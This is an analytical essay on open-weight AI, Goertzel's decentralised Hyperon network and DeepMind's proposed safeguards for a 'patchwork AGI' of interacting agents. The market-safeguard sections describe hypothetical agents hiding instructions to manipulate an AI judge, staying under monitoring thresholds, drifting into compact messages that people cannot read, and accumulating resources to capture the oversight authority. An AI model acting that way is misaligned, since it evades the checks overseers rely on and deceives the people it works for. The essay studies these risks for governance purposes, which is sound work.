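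Scott Alexander takes misuse more seriously but still opposes a pre-emptive ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he writes that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, and that they could determine whether people enter an AI economy as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He doubts that open weights will last. He expects a small disaster before any large one, because AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects governments to react strongly to the small one.

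About nine doublings separate the two. If each took four months, governments would have three years to notice an attack and respond, but if each took one month, they would have only nine months. Alexander acknowledges that the strongest objection is that attacks are rare, so the warning might not come in time. A ban after the first attack also couldn't recall weights already in circulation. It could only stop the release of stronger ones, and only if it bound foreign developers too. The plan therefore works only if people with old copies can't improve them much. Alexander thinks this is true now, because people can use an open model without being able to run a frontier lab.

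Open weights also let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI calls the usual release "open distribution", because researchers can run the model but can't see what it was trained on. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, more than any single university has.

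Elizabeth Seger directs digital policy at Demos, a British think tank. Mozilla (2025) describes Demos as treating openness as a way to make the AI ecosystem more resilient. In earlier work, according to GovAI's *Elizabeth Seger*, she and her colleagues weighed the risks and benefits of open-sourcing highly capable models and looked at other ways to achieve the same goals. Some of those goals don't require publishing the weights. A developer could give researchers deep access on its own servers, and a regulator could cap prices. But a user who wants a model that nobody else can switch off can't rely on hosted access, and needs the weights and a machine to run them on.

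### Who pays for the next model

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks open-weight models will slow AI down because they deter spending on data centres and other capital. He called them "inherently decelerationist" on 17 July, the day after the release of Kimi K3. According to cloudmagazin (2026), investors can't earn back the billions that the next leading model costs if a free competitor soon matches every one. Ball thinks the probable end point is "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

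The first part of this depends on how long a lead lasts. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on a model and earns an extra $1 billion a month until someone gives away an equally good model. The lab breaks even if the lead lasts six months and loses half its money if the lead lasts three. Faster imitation reduces the incentive to invest, as Ball says, but the lab could respond by spending less on each model, which would slow progress without stopping it. That slowdown would count in favour of open weights for anyone who, like Favaro and Clark, wants an option to slow frontier development.

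Stout thinks the second part confuses a commodity with communism. Economists call something a public good if one person's use takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can be excluded. Open-source software fits that definition, and private companies supply it. Linux, a free operating system, became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, as profits moved to other layers. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones pose little threat, and if they stop, the best models weren't worth the price.

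That last step does not necessarily follow, since a lab may stop investing because a rival copies its work cheaply, even though customers valued the work. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if open developers train on closed models' outputs, they are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". These developers would have less to copy if the closed labs spent less.

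Linux also runs on a computer that its user already owns. By contrast, *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) stresses that a large model needs continual access to specialised processors, and that a few hosting companies bear much of the burden of providing it. Although the weights are a public good, using them depends on processors, which are an ordinary private good. The paper's proposed remedy, that open source "must go public", resembles the future Ball fears.

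Private sponsors may still be enough to fund open models, and Bedor lists several with commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia sells chips whichever model runs on them, and has released models of its own. Start-ups can sell services around a free model, and Google or Meta might give one away to undercut a rival's advertising business. These incentives are a better answer to Ball than the general comparison with Linux. They also suggest that companies selling what the models run on would end up funding them.

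Ball doesn't oppose open weights in every respect. In an interview with Interconnects AI about Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, he guessed that the dispute would be "profoundly good for open weight AI" in the long run.

### Whom open weights free

Kelkar (2026), in an essay on the history of open-source software, argues that people can share code for very different reasons. In the first decades of computing, customers often received source code with their machines and changed it themselves. AT&T's Bell Labs licensed its Unix operating system for as little as $150 to universities, where programmers modified it freely. The free software movement later wanted ordinary computer users to have that kind of freedom. Open source is thriving today, but in Kelkar's account it mainly freed developers. He doesn't call this a betrayal, since the world changed around the movement. But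 he thinks supporters of open weights must decide whom they want to free.

A hospital that runs an open model can inspect it, adapt it and keep it running, but a patient whose letter the model drafts can't, and may not know which model the hospital uses. Open weights can still help people who never download anything, because several companies can host the same model and customers can switch companies and keep using it. Coding agents may also help people who can't program to install and adapt a model, though the cost of hardware remains a problem for anyone on a normal budget.

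Scott makes a broader criticism of both sides of the industry's argument. Four days after the letter for open weights, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed another, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Scott argues that the first letter would spread corporate products through society, the second would let insiders define the dangers, and neither would change who owns the systems. The signatories of the letter for open weights include Nvidia, which leads in advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead in cloud computing. A government agency with large files on its citizens can also do far more with a free model than those citizens can, including surveillance. Neither letter would give a say to the workers who label data and screen disturbing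 material.

The ownership point seems right. An abstract reproduced by The Living Library similarly reports that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". The point weakens the signatories' claim that open weights keep the gains of AI broadly shared, but it matters less to the case for allowing people to publish, because a ban would not give workers or the public any ownership either. Scott grants that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some independence from commercial services.

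The Centre for Future Generations doubts that open models would give Europe even that kind of independence, because the leading ones are Chinese and adopting them would swap one dependency for another. The new dependency would be milder in one respect, because a Chinese developer or its government could withhold the next version but couldn't disable the copies that European companies already run.

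### A network that nobody owns

Goertzel shares the worry about a few companies holding AGI, but also accepts much of the case against open weights. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he rejects both the "opaque corporate fortress" and an uncoordinated swarm of open models that nobody can read.

Goertzel's alternative is Hyperon, an AI framework that combines neural networks with step-by-step logical reasoning and with programs that evolve by trial and selection. It would run on ASI Chain, a blockchain his colleagues are building. A blockchain is a form of shared record, and this one would also coordinate computers around the world that have no common owner. He believes Hyperon can do without giant data centres because its preferred learning methods let each part of a neural network learn mostly from neighbouring parts. Ordinary computers could then share the work over ordinary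 connections.

He criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for treating one lever as if it controlled everything, whether that is the speed of development or the country that leads. For him, the choice between open and closed systems depends on seven conditions:

| Condition | Question | How the answer tips the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoint** | Does the first AGI need huge, expensive machines? | If it does, governments can watch and limit it, so keeping it closed is a real option. If it runs on scattered ordinary computers, that option mostly disappears. |
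| **Observability** | Can people see what the system is doing, and whether someone has altered or copied it? | A readable system is safer to share. An unreadable one is dangerous inside a company as well as outside. |
| **Takeoff** | Does self-improvement speed up gradually or suddenly? | After a gradual rise, the leader has a business advantage. After a sudden one, the leader may control the future, so a closed leader is a much greater risk. |
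| **Forkability** | Can someone split off a copy and run it alone? | If so, one bad actor with a copy is the main danger, which favours restriction. If not, the main danger is bad government of the shared system. |
| **Lead-scaling** | Does a large group keep pulling ahead of a small one? | If so, a shared network can outrun people who leave it. If small groups catch up cheaply, it can't. |
| **Offence-defence** | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many watchful members help where defenders can repair the damage. They help much less against a released virus. |
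| **Stewardship** | Do those in charge want what is good for people, and are they competent? | A company or state answers first to profit or national power. A network may answer to a wider group, unless its largest members capture it. |

Goertzel argues that the answer is favourable for his design, Hyperon, on almost every row of the table. He says people could read its chains of reasoning and watch it improve in small steps, and thousands of members could look for faults. He doesn't claim to know how fast takeoff will be.

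Goertzel's answer on chokepoints is odd, though, because he treats the spread of AGI to ordinary computers as a fact everyone must adapt to, but also writes that this is "the world this architecture brings about". He says that a pause could never be enforced in such a world, but if Hyperon worked as he hopes, it would itself remove a means of control that governments might otherwise have had. His best reply is that somebody else would find a similar method anyway, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

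### Why a copy should fall behind

Forkability matters most to the argument. A fork is a copy that someone splits off and runs under separate control, and a downloaded model is very easy to fork. Suppose that a tenth of the network's members want to leave and use its intelligence for an attack. In Goertzel's account, their problem develops as follows:

1. They copy the public code and whatever knowledge their own machines hold.
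2. They remove the goals that the network had taught the system. Nothing in the code prevents this.
3. They lose what exists only in the live network, such as a model of the world that all members keep updating, a market of specialised agents, and the reputations by which members decide whom to trust.
4. From then on, only their own work improves the copy, while everyone else's work improves the network.

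Goertzel calls this a "soft moat". Its strength depends on lead-scaling. In a simple model, the network doubles its capability every six months, and a group's speed of improvement is proportional to its size raised to the power a. A group with a tenth of the members would then improve its copy at 0.1^a times the network's speed.

If a = 1, they work at a tenth of the speed. After a year the network has become four times as capable and the copy about 1.15 times, which makes the network about 3.5 times as capable as the copy. If a = 0.2, they work at 63% of the speed and the copy becomes 2.4 times as capable, so the network is about 1.7 times as capable as the copy. Goertzel gives no estimate of a, and the value could differ a lot between kinds of work.

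Even a large lead over a fork may not help if a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that level is 1, and a fork always keeps a tenth of the network's capability at the time of the split. When the network's capability is 8, a new fork has 0.8, which is too little to cause a catastrophe. When the network doubles to 16, a new fork has 1.6, which is enough. The network is ten times as capable as the new fork in both cases, but new forks become more dangerous as it grows.

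Goertzel himself raises a version of this problem. He imagines a group of scientists and terrorists with a system a tenth as intelligent as the global network, which is enough to design a deadly pathogen. They release the pathogen and hide in a bunker for a month. The network would need broad superiority to detect and contain them, while they need an advantage in only one field. He replies that corporate secrecy offers no robust protection either, because spies can steal a closed model.

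### Dividing up the controller

A second post, Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, proposes keeping every fork of the network below the danger line. The aim is Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W), where W is the live network, θ is the danger line, Cap(W) is what the whole network can do, and Fork(W) is the most that an attacker could extract or rebuild with a given budget and time.

Goertzel starts with inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses which step to take next. Logic allows so many possible steps that choosing well is the hard part, and the system has to learn it from experience. A network that has reasoned about biology, finance and many other fields can combine what it learned in each, so it would choose better than a copy trained on one field. But an attacker could copy the finished controller, so Goertzel doesn't want any single machine to ever hold all of it.

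The method begins with secret sharing, an established technique in cryptography. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and three machines each receive one point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two machines can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7 where x = 0. One machine alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through its point. Real schemes use a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

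The machines can also calculate with secrets without putting them back together, which cryptographers call secure multiparty computation. If a second secret, 5, lies on the line y = 5 + 2x, the machines hold 7, 9 and 11. Each machine adds its two numbers and gets 17, 22 or 27. Those points lie on y = 12 + 5x, so the group can find the sum of the secrets, 12, at x = 0 without anyone seeing either secret.

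Goertzel would divide the controller among many machines in this way and reveal only the next action, such as a request for a particular premise or a refusal to continue. Encryption takes a lot of computation, so most reasoning would run normally and only the controller would be encrypted. The number and kind of machines would depend on the task. An ordinary question might need no special permission, but one that drew on biology, chemistry and security could need trusted machines from each field, independent validators and a vote by the network's governing body. An attacker would have to win over that whole coalition or rebuild the network.

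The third route, which Goertzel considers the main remaining attack, is to watch the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation on them, as in distillation. He would limit and monitor queries, and keep changing the controller so that an imitation goes out of date. One careless debugging log could also expose the controller. The protection would be weak in the network's early years, before it had learned much worth dividing up, and an authorised coalition could at any time ask the network to do something terrible.

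The method also conflicts with Part 1's case for observability, where Goertzel argues that people will be able to inspect a decentralised system's thinking, while a corporate lab keeps its system's thinking hidden. In Part 2, nobody may ever see the whole of the system's most dangerous part. The audits, limited disclosures and human review he proposes would let people check some of what the controller does. But people would still have to judge its policy mostly from its behaviour, which is the weakness he finds in large neural networks.

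### What the argument needs

Most of this matters only if Hyperon reaches AGI on ordinary hardware. Goertzel is "increasingly optimistic" that his team will soon outperform the large companies' models in some practical ways, and reports that its agents can revise their own code. That is a long way from general intelligence on scattered computers. The strongest models today come from companies with enormous data centres. If one of those companies reaches AGI first, governments will still have a chokepoint, and lead-scaling may give the soft moat to that company rather than to a network that starts late.

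Goertzel's network would also have to do useful work better than ordinary hosted services. Otherwise few people would join, and its safety depends on being large. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025) asks whether earlier blockchain projects offer any value beyond centralised AI services.

Goertzel accepts that, even if all of this worked, a well-funded government might rebuild much of the network's advantage outside it, and that rich members could take over from inside. If votes are allocated by money invested and a decision needs 60% of them, four investors who together hold 65% can authorise anything, however many machines take part. He wants reputation to count as well as money, and constitutional limits on what any majority may do, but he calls capture an unsolved problem.

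Giving weight to reputation makes false identities more valuable. A rich member could run a thousand machines under a thousand names and have them vouch for one another. The network therefore needs a reliable way to tell whether machines belong to different people, and whoever controls that check could admit or exclude members much as a central host does.

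## The case for governing the interactions between agents

The arguments for few holders and for many both assume that somebody holds the dangerous system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) considers a system that nobody holds as a whole. This "patchwork AGI" is made up of agents that individually fall short of general intelligence and may belong to hundreds of different owners. A regulator could license every model involved, and each developer could test its own agent carefully, without anyone examining what the agents can do together.

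*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. Suppose one agent can copy a hospital's encrypted files but can't read them, and another has the key but no access to the files. Testing each agent separately would show that it can't read patient records, but the two can read them by working together.

### How the pieces could add up

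Tomašev and colleagues start from the observation that AI models have uneven skills and may solve a doctoral-level problem, then fail at something trivial. Developers add tools and software suited to one field, which can make an agent better at its own job and worse at others. The agents as a group then have complementary skills, and an agent that can find and hire the right specialist doesn't need the skill itself.

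Specialists are also cheaper than frontier models, and may remain slightly cheaper even if the price of frontier models falls a lot. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect much of the progress to come from systems that route each task to a suitable agent. They think protocols such as MCP and A2A may matter as much as the agents' skills, because specialists that can't find one another remain isolated. If standards make connecting agents almost free, the network could grow dense before anyone has built the safety infrastructure for it.

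A patchwork AGI might also have no clear moment of arrival. Skills could accumulate slowly, or somebody could release a better orchestrator that suddenly combines agents already in use. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents buy skills from one another. The network could also hire people for physical errands or expert opinions. Tomašev and colleagues would call this a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and the people did only narrow tasks. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, warns financial regulators that tests of individual agents could miss such a development.

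An important predecessor of this idea is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with bounded tasks such as translation, design or planning. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could expand to cover whatever people wanted done. It would then be general even if no single service was. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, and thought it left little practical reason to build a self-modifying AGI agent.

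Drexler saw the division into parts as mostly beneficial, because engineers can test a component separately, limit the information it receives, and have independently built systems check one another's work. He devoted a short section to the risk that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and called for more study. Tomašev and colleagues make a version of that risk their main subject. They worry most about networks that form spontaneously, since a developer who designs a modular system can at least build in safeguards.

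Drexler's model only partly describes today's AI industry. Companies sell AI models as services, but they have put enormous effort into making single models more general.

### What a stronger single model changes

If one model could do every job well and cheaply, much of the reason for a patchwork of agents would disappear. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on questions that required linking several facts. Each had the same budget of thinking tokens, the units of text a model produces while it reasons. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

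Tran and Kiela explain this with an inequality from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much information one thing contains about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal reader of the whole text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

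*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. Adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, and more tasks pass that mark as models improve. Teams did up to 70% worse than a single agent at sequential planning, but up to 80.8% better at financial analysis, which is the job in Tomašev and colleagues' example.

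Other findings are also mixed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that a separate planning agent helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent was consistently more cost-efficient. *PublicAgent* (2025) reports that specialist agents helped even the strongest model it tested, GPT OSS 120B. That model is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the paper's advice to use teams with frontier models too goes beyond its evidence.

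Real models don't read long texts perfectly, which may explain much of the disagreement. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare the errors that build up as an agent's working text gets longer with the information lost at each handover between agents. In their example of reconciling a ledger, which uses assumed numbers, a single agent gets through 10 transactions without an error about 84% of the time. A chain of agents that each handle one transaction and pass on a summary manages about 75%. With 40 transactions, the single agent succeeds about 15% of the time and the chain about 30%. In a test with one model, agents that each handled five steps beat a single agent on tasks of 20, 50 and 100 steps, as Anchan and Sen had predicted.

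A single agent can get some of the same benefit by summarising its finished work and continuing from the summary. So a long job doesn't by itself require a network of agents, let alone one with many owners.

Separate ownership is a stronger reason to use multiple agents. Tran and Kiela's inequality compares a team with one agent that sees everything, but such an agent may not exist if another company owns the archive behind the financial report. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly finds multi-agent systems most defensible where the agents really differ, for example in their permissions, sensors or institutional owners.

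Skill alone is a weaker reason to expect many agents instead of one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a general system won't match the best specialists unless it develops specialised parts internally. If it does, one company could put all the specialists inside a single model, leaving no market to govern. *Position* (2026), which defends agentic systems as a path to AGI, concedes there is no theoretical proof that they are superior overall.

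This gives only moderate support to the forecast that a network will reach general capability before a single model does. But the case for rules between agents depends much less on that forecast, because a buyer's general agent would have to negotiate with a seller's even if a single model came first. *AGIs as collectives* points out that the owner of a single AGI would have strong incentives to run many copies and let them share what they learn. Tomašev and colleagues also intend their framework for several AGIs that deal with one another.

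### A market as a safety device

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They don't expect any one layer to be enough. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten and the layers failed independently, all four would miss only one in ten thousand. If they all relied on the same flawed model, they might all miss the same one in ten.

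*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them and by how easily effects pass between them and the outside world. It predicts that the current path will lead to a vast, unplanned economy, probably with a permeable boundary. The alternative is to build a sandbox, a controlled environment where agents trade under chosen rules. Agents would get outside information only through approved gateways, and people would check consequential outputs, such as payments, before they took effect.

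Suppose the small software firm from the financial report wants its document-reading agent to work in such a market. The firm would first prove its legal identity and register a cryptographic identifier for the agent in a central directory. Any helpers the agent created would carry the same link to the firm, so anyone harmed could trace an action to a company they could take to court. Someone with many shell companies could still obtain many identities. The numbers can get very large where no such link is required. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

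The firm would also register the agent's role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools it may use and the databases it may read. Barriers between parts of the market would prevent a code-running agent from calling a data-access agent directly. Such requests would go through a slow, monitored gateway, which might catch the pair of agents in the hospital example. It would also slow legitimate jobs such as the financial report, which needs both kinds of agent.

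Good work would raise the agent's reputation and give it access to more sensitive jobs. After a breach of trust, the market could revoke its identity, freeze its deposit and flag its past transactions for investigation. This works only if the reviews are honest and reasonably critical. Linking agents to their legal owners should expose a firm that reviews itself under many names. But Reid and colleagues note that language models tend to give too much weight to praise when they combine reports about an agent, so a market would have to reward people and agents for reporting problems.

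Before a high-stakes job, the firm would put a deposit in escrow. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. In an invented example, an agent could earn its owner $5,000 by leaking a client's documents, and the overseer catches one leak in four. The deposit then has to exceed $20,000 to make leaking unprofitable on average. If the overseer also wrongly condemns 1% of honest jobs, the firm loses an average of $200 per honest job, so even a careful firm that earns $150 a job would leave the market.

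The terms of the job would be in a smart contract, a program that pays automatically when its conditions are met. The terms could forbid the use of certain data or cap the computing power. Software can easily check whether an agent exceeded a cap, but it can't tell whether a summary of an annual report is fair, so the contract would send the work and the terms to an AI judge and pay only if the judge passed the work. The document-reading agent could try to manipulate the judge, for instance by hiding an instruction to it in the summary. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the risk of manipulation, and want independent bodies to supply judges and test them strictly. A pass or fail verdict is also a crude way to settle a dispute over work that is mostly right.

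Circuit breakers, an idea from stock exchanges, would apply to the market as a whole. A sudden jump in transactions could trigger one, or a group of agents taking over an unusual share of the computing power. The first response would be higher charges or speed limits for the agents involved. In the worst case, all non-essential activity would pause until someone had understood and contained the problem. Agents might learn to stay just under a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret and change them. But a breaker can't stop activity outside its market. Reid and colleagues warn that no single operator could halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that an operator's legal right to interrupt everybody's business is unclear.

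### A fee on redundant data

A Pigouvian tax is a charge for the harm that an activity does to others. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a shared database that agents search by meaning. An agent that fills the database with near-copies makes everyone else's searches more expensive and less accurate, at no cost to itself. They propose a fee on each new entry that rises with its similarity to the verified entries already in the database.

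They don't suggest prices, so all the numbers in this example are invented. The fee is 10 cents times the similarity, and every entry earns its author 5 cents because other agents find it and hire the author.

| New entry | Similarity | Fee | Author's profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another summary of a well-covered annual report | 95% | 9.5 cents | −4.5 cents |
| Original analysis of a new filing | 10% | 1 cent | 4 cents |
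| Correction of one wrong figure in an old entry | 99% | 9.9 cents | −4.9 cents |
| Made-up rumour about a merger | 10% | 1 cent | 4 cents |

The fee works as intended for the first two entries. An author of 10,000 copied summaries would make $500 without it and lose $450 with it, while original analysis stays profitable. But the correction, which is probably the most useful entry, has the highest fee, and the rumour is as profitable as the analysis.

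Tomašev and colleagues intend the low fee for information that is both new and verifiable. They also accept that redundancy can be useful, and that a general version of the fee would need a different way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem. These qualifications could fix the last two rows, but only if somebody can check corrections and rumours without much effort. Checking is then harder than charging the fee, and the fee adds little without it.

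A simpler proposal is a tiny tax on every interaction, modelled on the taxes some economists want on rapid financial trades. At a hypothetical rate of a tenth of a cent, a million messages that probe other agents for weaknesses would cost $1,000, while an ordinary job with 40 messages would cost 4 cents. This would discourage spam, but a well-funded attacker would pay the tax.

### Standards, monitors and the law

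In the second layer, each agent would have to meet minimum standards before it could trade, including resistance to attacks and a reliable way for authorised people to stop it. An agent may have delegated parts of a job before it is stopped, so the market would also have to track and stop those subtasks. Tomašev and colleagues point to CaMeL, a system that controls where information may flow, as a defence against malicious instructions hidden in a web page or message. Even if the instructions deceive the model, CaMeL's rules can stop it from sending private data to the attacker.

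The third layer adds people and software that look for problems the market's built-in rules don't catch. Trained overseers from several independent bodies would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test groups of agents as well as individual ones. After an incident, investigators would use standardised logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs to trace how one action led to another.

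The fourth layer includes insurance and legal liability. Insurers could charge more to cover risky agents, and agents without cover could not enter the market. For harm that many agents cause together, Tomašev and colleagues look to company law, under which a court can hold a firm responsible without first identifying the employee at fault. The analogy is weakest for the case that worries them most, a patchwork of agents that forms spontaneously. Such a patchwork may lack the registered owners and assets that a firm has, so people who were harmed would have nobody obvious to sue.

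### Finding a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose to detect a patchwork AGI from a graph in which each agent is a point and each message, payment or delegated task is a link. Overseers would look for groups with unusually strong and stable links, which might be turning into an "intelligence core", and track what those groups can do. The clearest sign would be a group that routinely solved problems, across many fields, that none of its members could solve alone. A sudden jump in ability would be more worrying if the group was also accumulating resources. Since a patchwork AGI may emerge gradually, overseers would also watch how fast collective capability grows.

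An overseer could learn little from the shape of the graph alone, and would need to know the content and difficulty of the agents' work. The four agents behind the financial report would form a tight group if they worked together every day, but so would the companies in any ordinary supply chain. If the four then began to design drugs and manage factories as well, the links between them might look much the same. The group's membership could also keep changing, since owners can delete, copy and restart agents, and agents can create helpers or proxies.

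A graph of pairs can also miss a capability that needs several ingredients at once. According to *Safety is Non-Compositional*, 42.6% of real task records from agents with several tools contain such joint dependencies, which pairwise graphs can't represent accurately. The practical tools are also at an early stage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents a detailed architecture for agent economies, but acknowledges that the architecture monitors only single agents and pairs, and can't detect an AGI emerging across the network. Reid and colleagues add that on the open internet, no platform sits between all the agents, so none could collect the whole graph.

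There might be little time to react. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models agents that meet in pairs and do best when one goes ahead and the other waits. Agents average 4 points each in coordinated pairs and 2.5 in uncoordinated ones. Each agent has a lasting identity, based on its past actions, that others can partly see. Stable roles emerge once the product of four factors exceeds 1: how long identities last, how well agents interpret signals, how clear the signals are, and how strong the shared conventions are.

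For example, if the product is 0.8, no roles form. If the platform makes the signals 30% clearer, the product rises to 1.04 and agents begin to specialise. No individual agent has become more capable, so tests of single agents would miss the change. Depending on the conventions, new roles may appear steadily or all at once. In Puelma Touzel's model, a monitor could predict a sudden wave of new roles by measuring how the agents' identities vary together beforehand, but not by counting roles alone. This is a mathematical model of very simple agents, so it shows how a sudden wave could happen but not how likely one is.

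In the model, lasting identities that others can read help push the product above 1. A directory and a reputation system make agents in a market easier to hold responsible, but they could also make it easier for those agents to coordinate. The platform's operator could make the signals less clear, but this would also reduce useful cooperation somewhat.

### Is a network easier to govern?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Nobody can fully read the reasoning inside a large neural network, but a market operator can record transactions, slow them down or refuse a payment. This is plausible for a market that agents can't leave, but less convincing elsewhere because of several difficulties the paper itself raises.

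One problem is leakage. A financial report that never leaves the sandbox is no use to an investment firm's clients. Once it leaves, it could carry a false figure that moves a share price, or a hidden instruction to another agent. Every channel that makes the market useful can also let something harmful out. Tomašev and colleagues sensibly want to start with narrow, controllable markets to learn which gates on these channels work, but the safest of these markets may be too limited to show how a large one would behave.

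Human checks at the gates may not keep up either. If agents in a market have a million interactions a day and 1% of them need human approval, people would have to review 10,000 a day. At five minutes each, that would take about 104 people working eight hours a day, and ten times as many interactions would require ten times as many reviewers. Automated alarms can narrow the search, but many of them will be false when dangerous groups of agents are rare. If one group in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 99% of dangerous groups but also flags 1% of harmless ones, reviewers will investigate about a hundred harmless groups for every dangerous one.

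A capable group could also deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues consider using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones, but say its safety needs more research as the stronger systems approach AGI.

Safer agents might also lose business, because safety checks take time and computing power. A careful agent might charge $1.20 for a job that a careless one does for $1.00. If the careless agent has a 1% chance per job of causing $30 of harm to others, a 30-cent charge would cover that risk, raising its price to $1.30 and making the careful agent cheaper. But if the estimated chance is only 0.5%, which is too low, the charge is 15 cents and the careless agent is still cheaper at $1.15. Tomašev and colleagues admit that such risks are often hard to estimate in advance. They also propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, which helps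 only if buyers are willing to pay the higher price. And if agents can trade outside the market, the careless one can go back to charging $1.00.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents might gradually move from ordinary language to compact formats that people can't interpret, because these are more efficient. The market could require a plain-language explanation with each message, but the explanation might not match the agent's actual reasoning. An operator who can't read the messages can still slow or stop them, which is somewhat better than having no controls. However, shutting down an open network would require the owners of many agents to cooperate, while a company running an AGI on its own servers can shut everything down itself.

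### Who runs the directory

Nearly all of these devices need an authority. Someone has to run the central directory, decide which documents prove ownership, hold the deposits, choose the AI judges and set the secret thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework requires some centralised enforcement, even though it governs a decentralised economy. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the possible penalties and the steps between them public, but still relies on an enforcement engine to apply the penalties.

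Kim and colleagues' experiments give one reason to want a central checkpoint. Errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked independently and unchecked, but only 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked their work. That coordinator had the same goal as the agents, whereas a market authority would have to judge between firms with opposing interests. The experiments therefore show that a checkpoint can catch mistakes, but not that it would be impartial.

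The paper acknowledges that powerful people could take over the central infrastructure and disable or bypass the safeguards, or use them as weapons. For example, they could remove a competitor's agent from the directory or seize its deposit. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork AGI might capture the authority itself. A group of agents could gradually build up the means to do this, since more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals and could spend the profits on more computing power. The framework includes limits on how much power and computing any agent, group or owner can accumulate, but the same authority might have to enforce those limits against the group trying to capture it.

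Splitting up the authority would help with some of this. The paper calls for several independent oversight bodies and for licensed private auditors and insurers that compete to certify compliance. Having several directories would make it harder for one party to capture the whole market, but an agent banned from one directory might then move to another. Reid and colleagues note that, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that an identity is no longer valid.

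Tomašev and colleagues mostly leave capture as an open problem. Their rules would make capture harder to notice, because the market would hide its internal design and triggers from participants to prevent gaming. A firm whose agent was suspended couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a real alarm or a favour to a competitor. An outside inspector with access to the triggers could check, but the firm would need a reason to trust whoever appointed the inspector.

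## Can powerful AI be kept in few hands, and what has open release done?

An authority that runs a market for agents can expel an agent, but it can't take back a model that the agent's owner has downloaded. The value of its rules therefore depends partly on which models people outside the market can run. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a leading lab can keep a new capability to itself for several months, but probably not for several years. There is much less evidence on whether open release has caused serious harm, partly because such harm would be hard to trace.

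### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by testing an open model, finding the closed model with about the same score, and counting the months between their release dates. Britain's AI Security Institute did this for hacking skills in July 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models: GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

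One part of the test has 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need someone with ten years in the field. The other part is a simulated break-in at a company, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The US government's testing body, CAISI, also tested GLM-5.2 on both general ability and hacking.

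| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4 months |
| Britain's 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5 months |
| Britain's simulated break-in | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | just under 7 months |
| American hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4 months |
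| American tests of general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 6 months |

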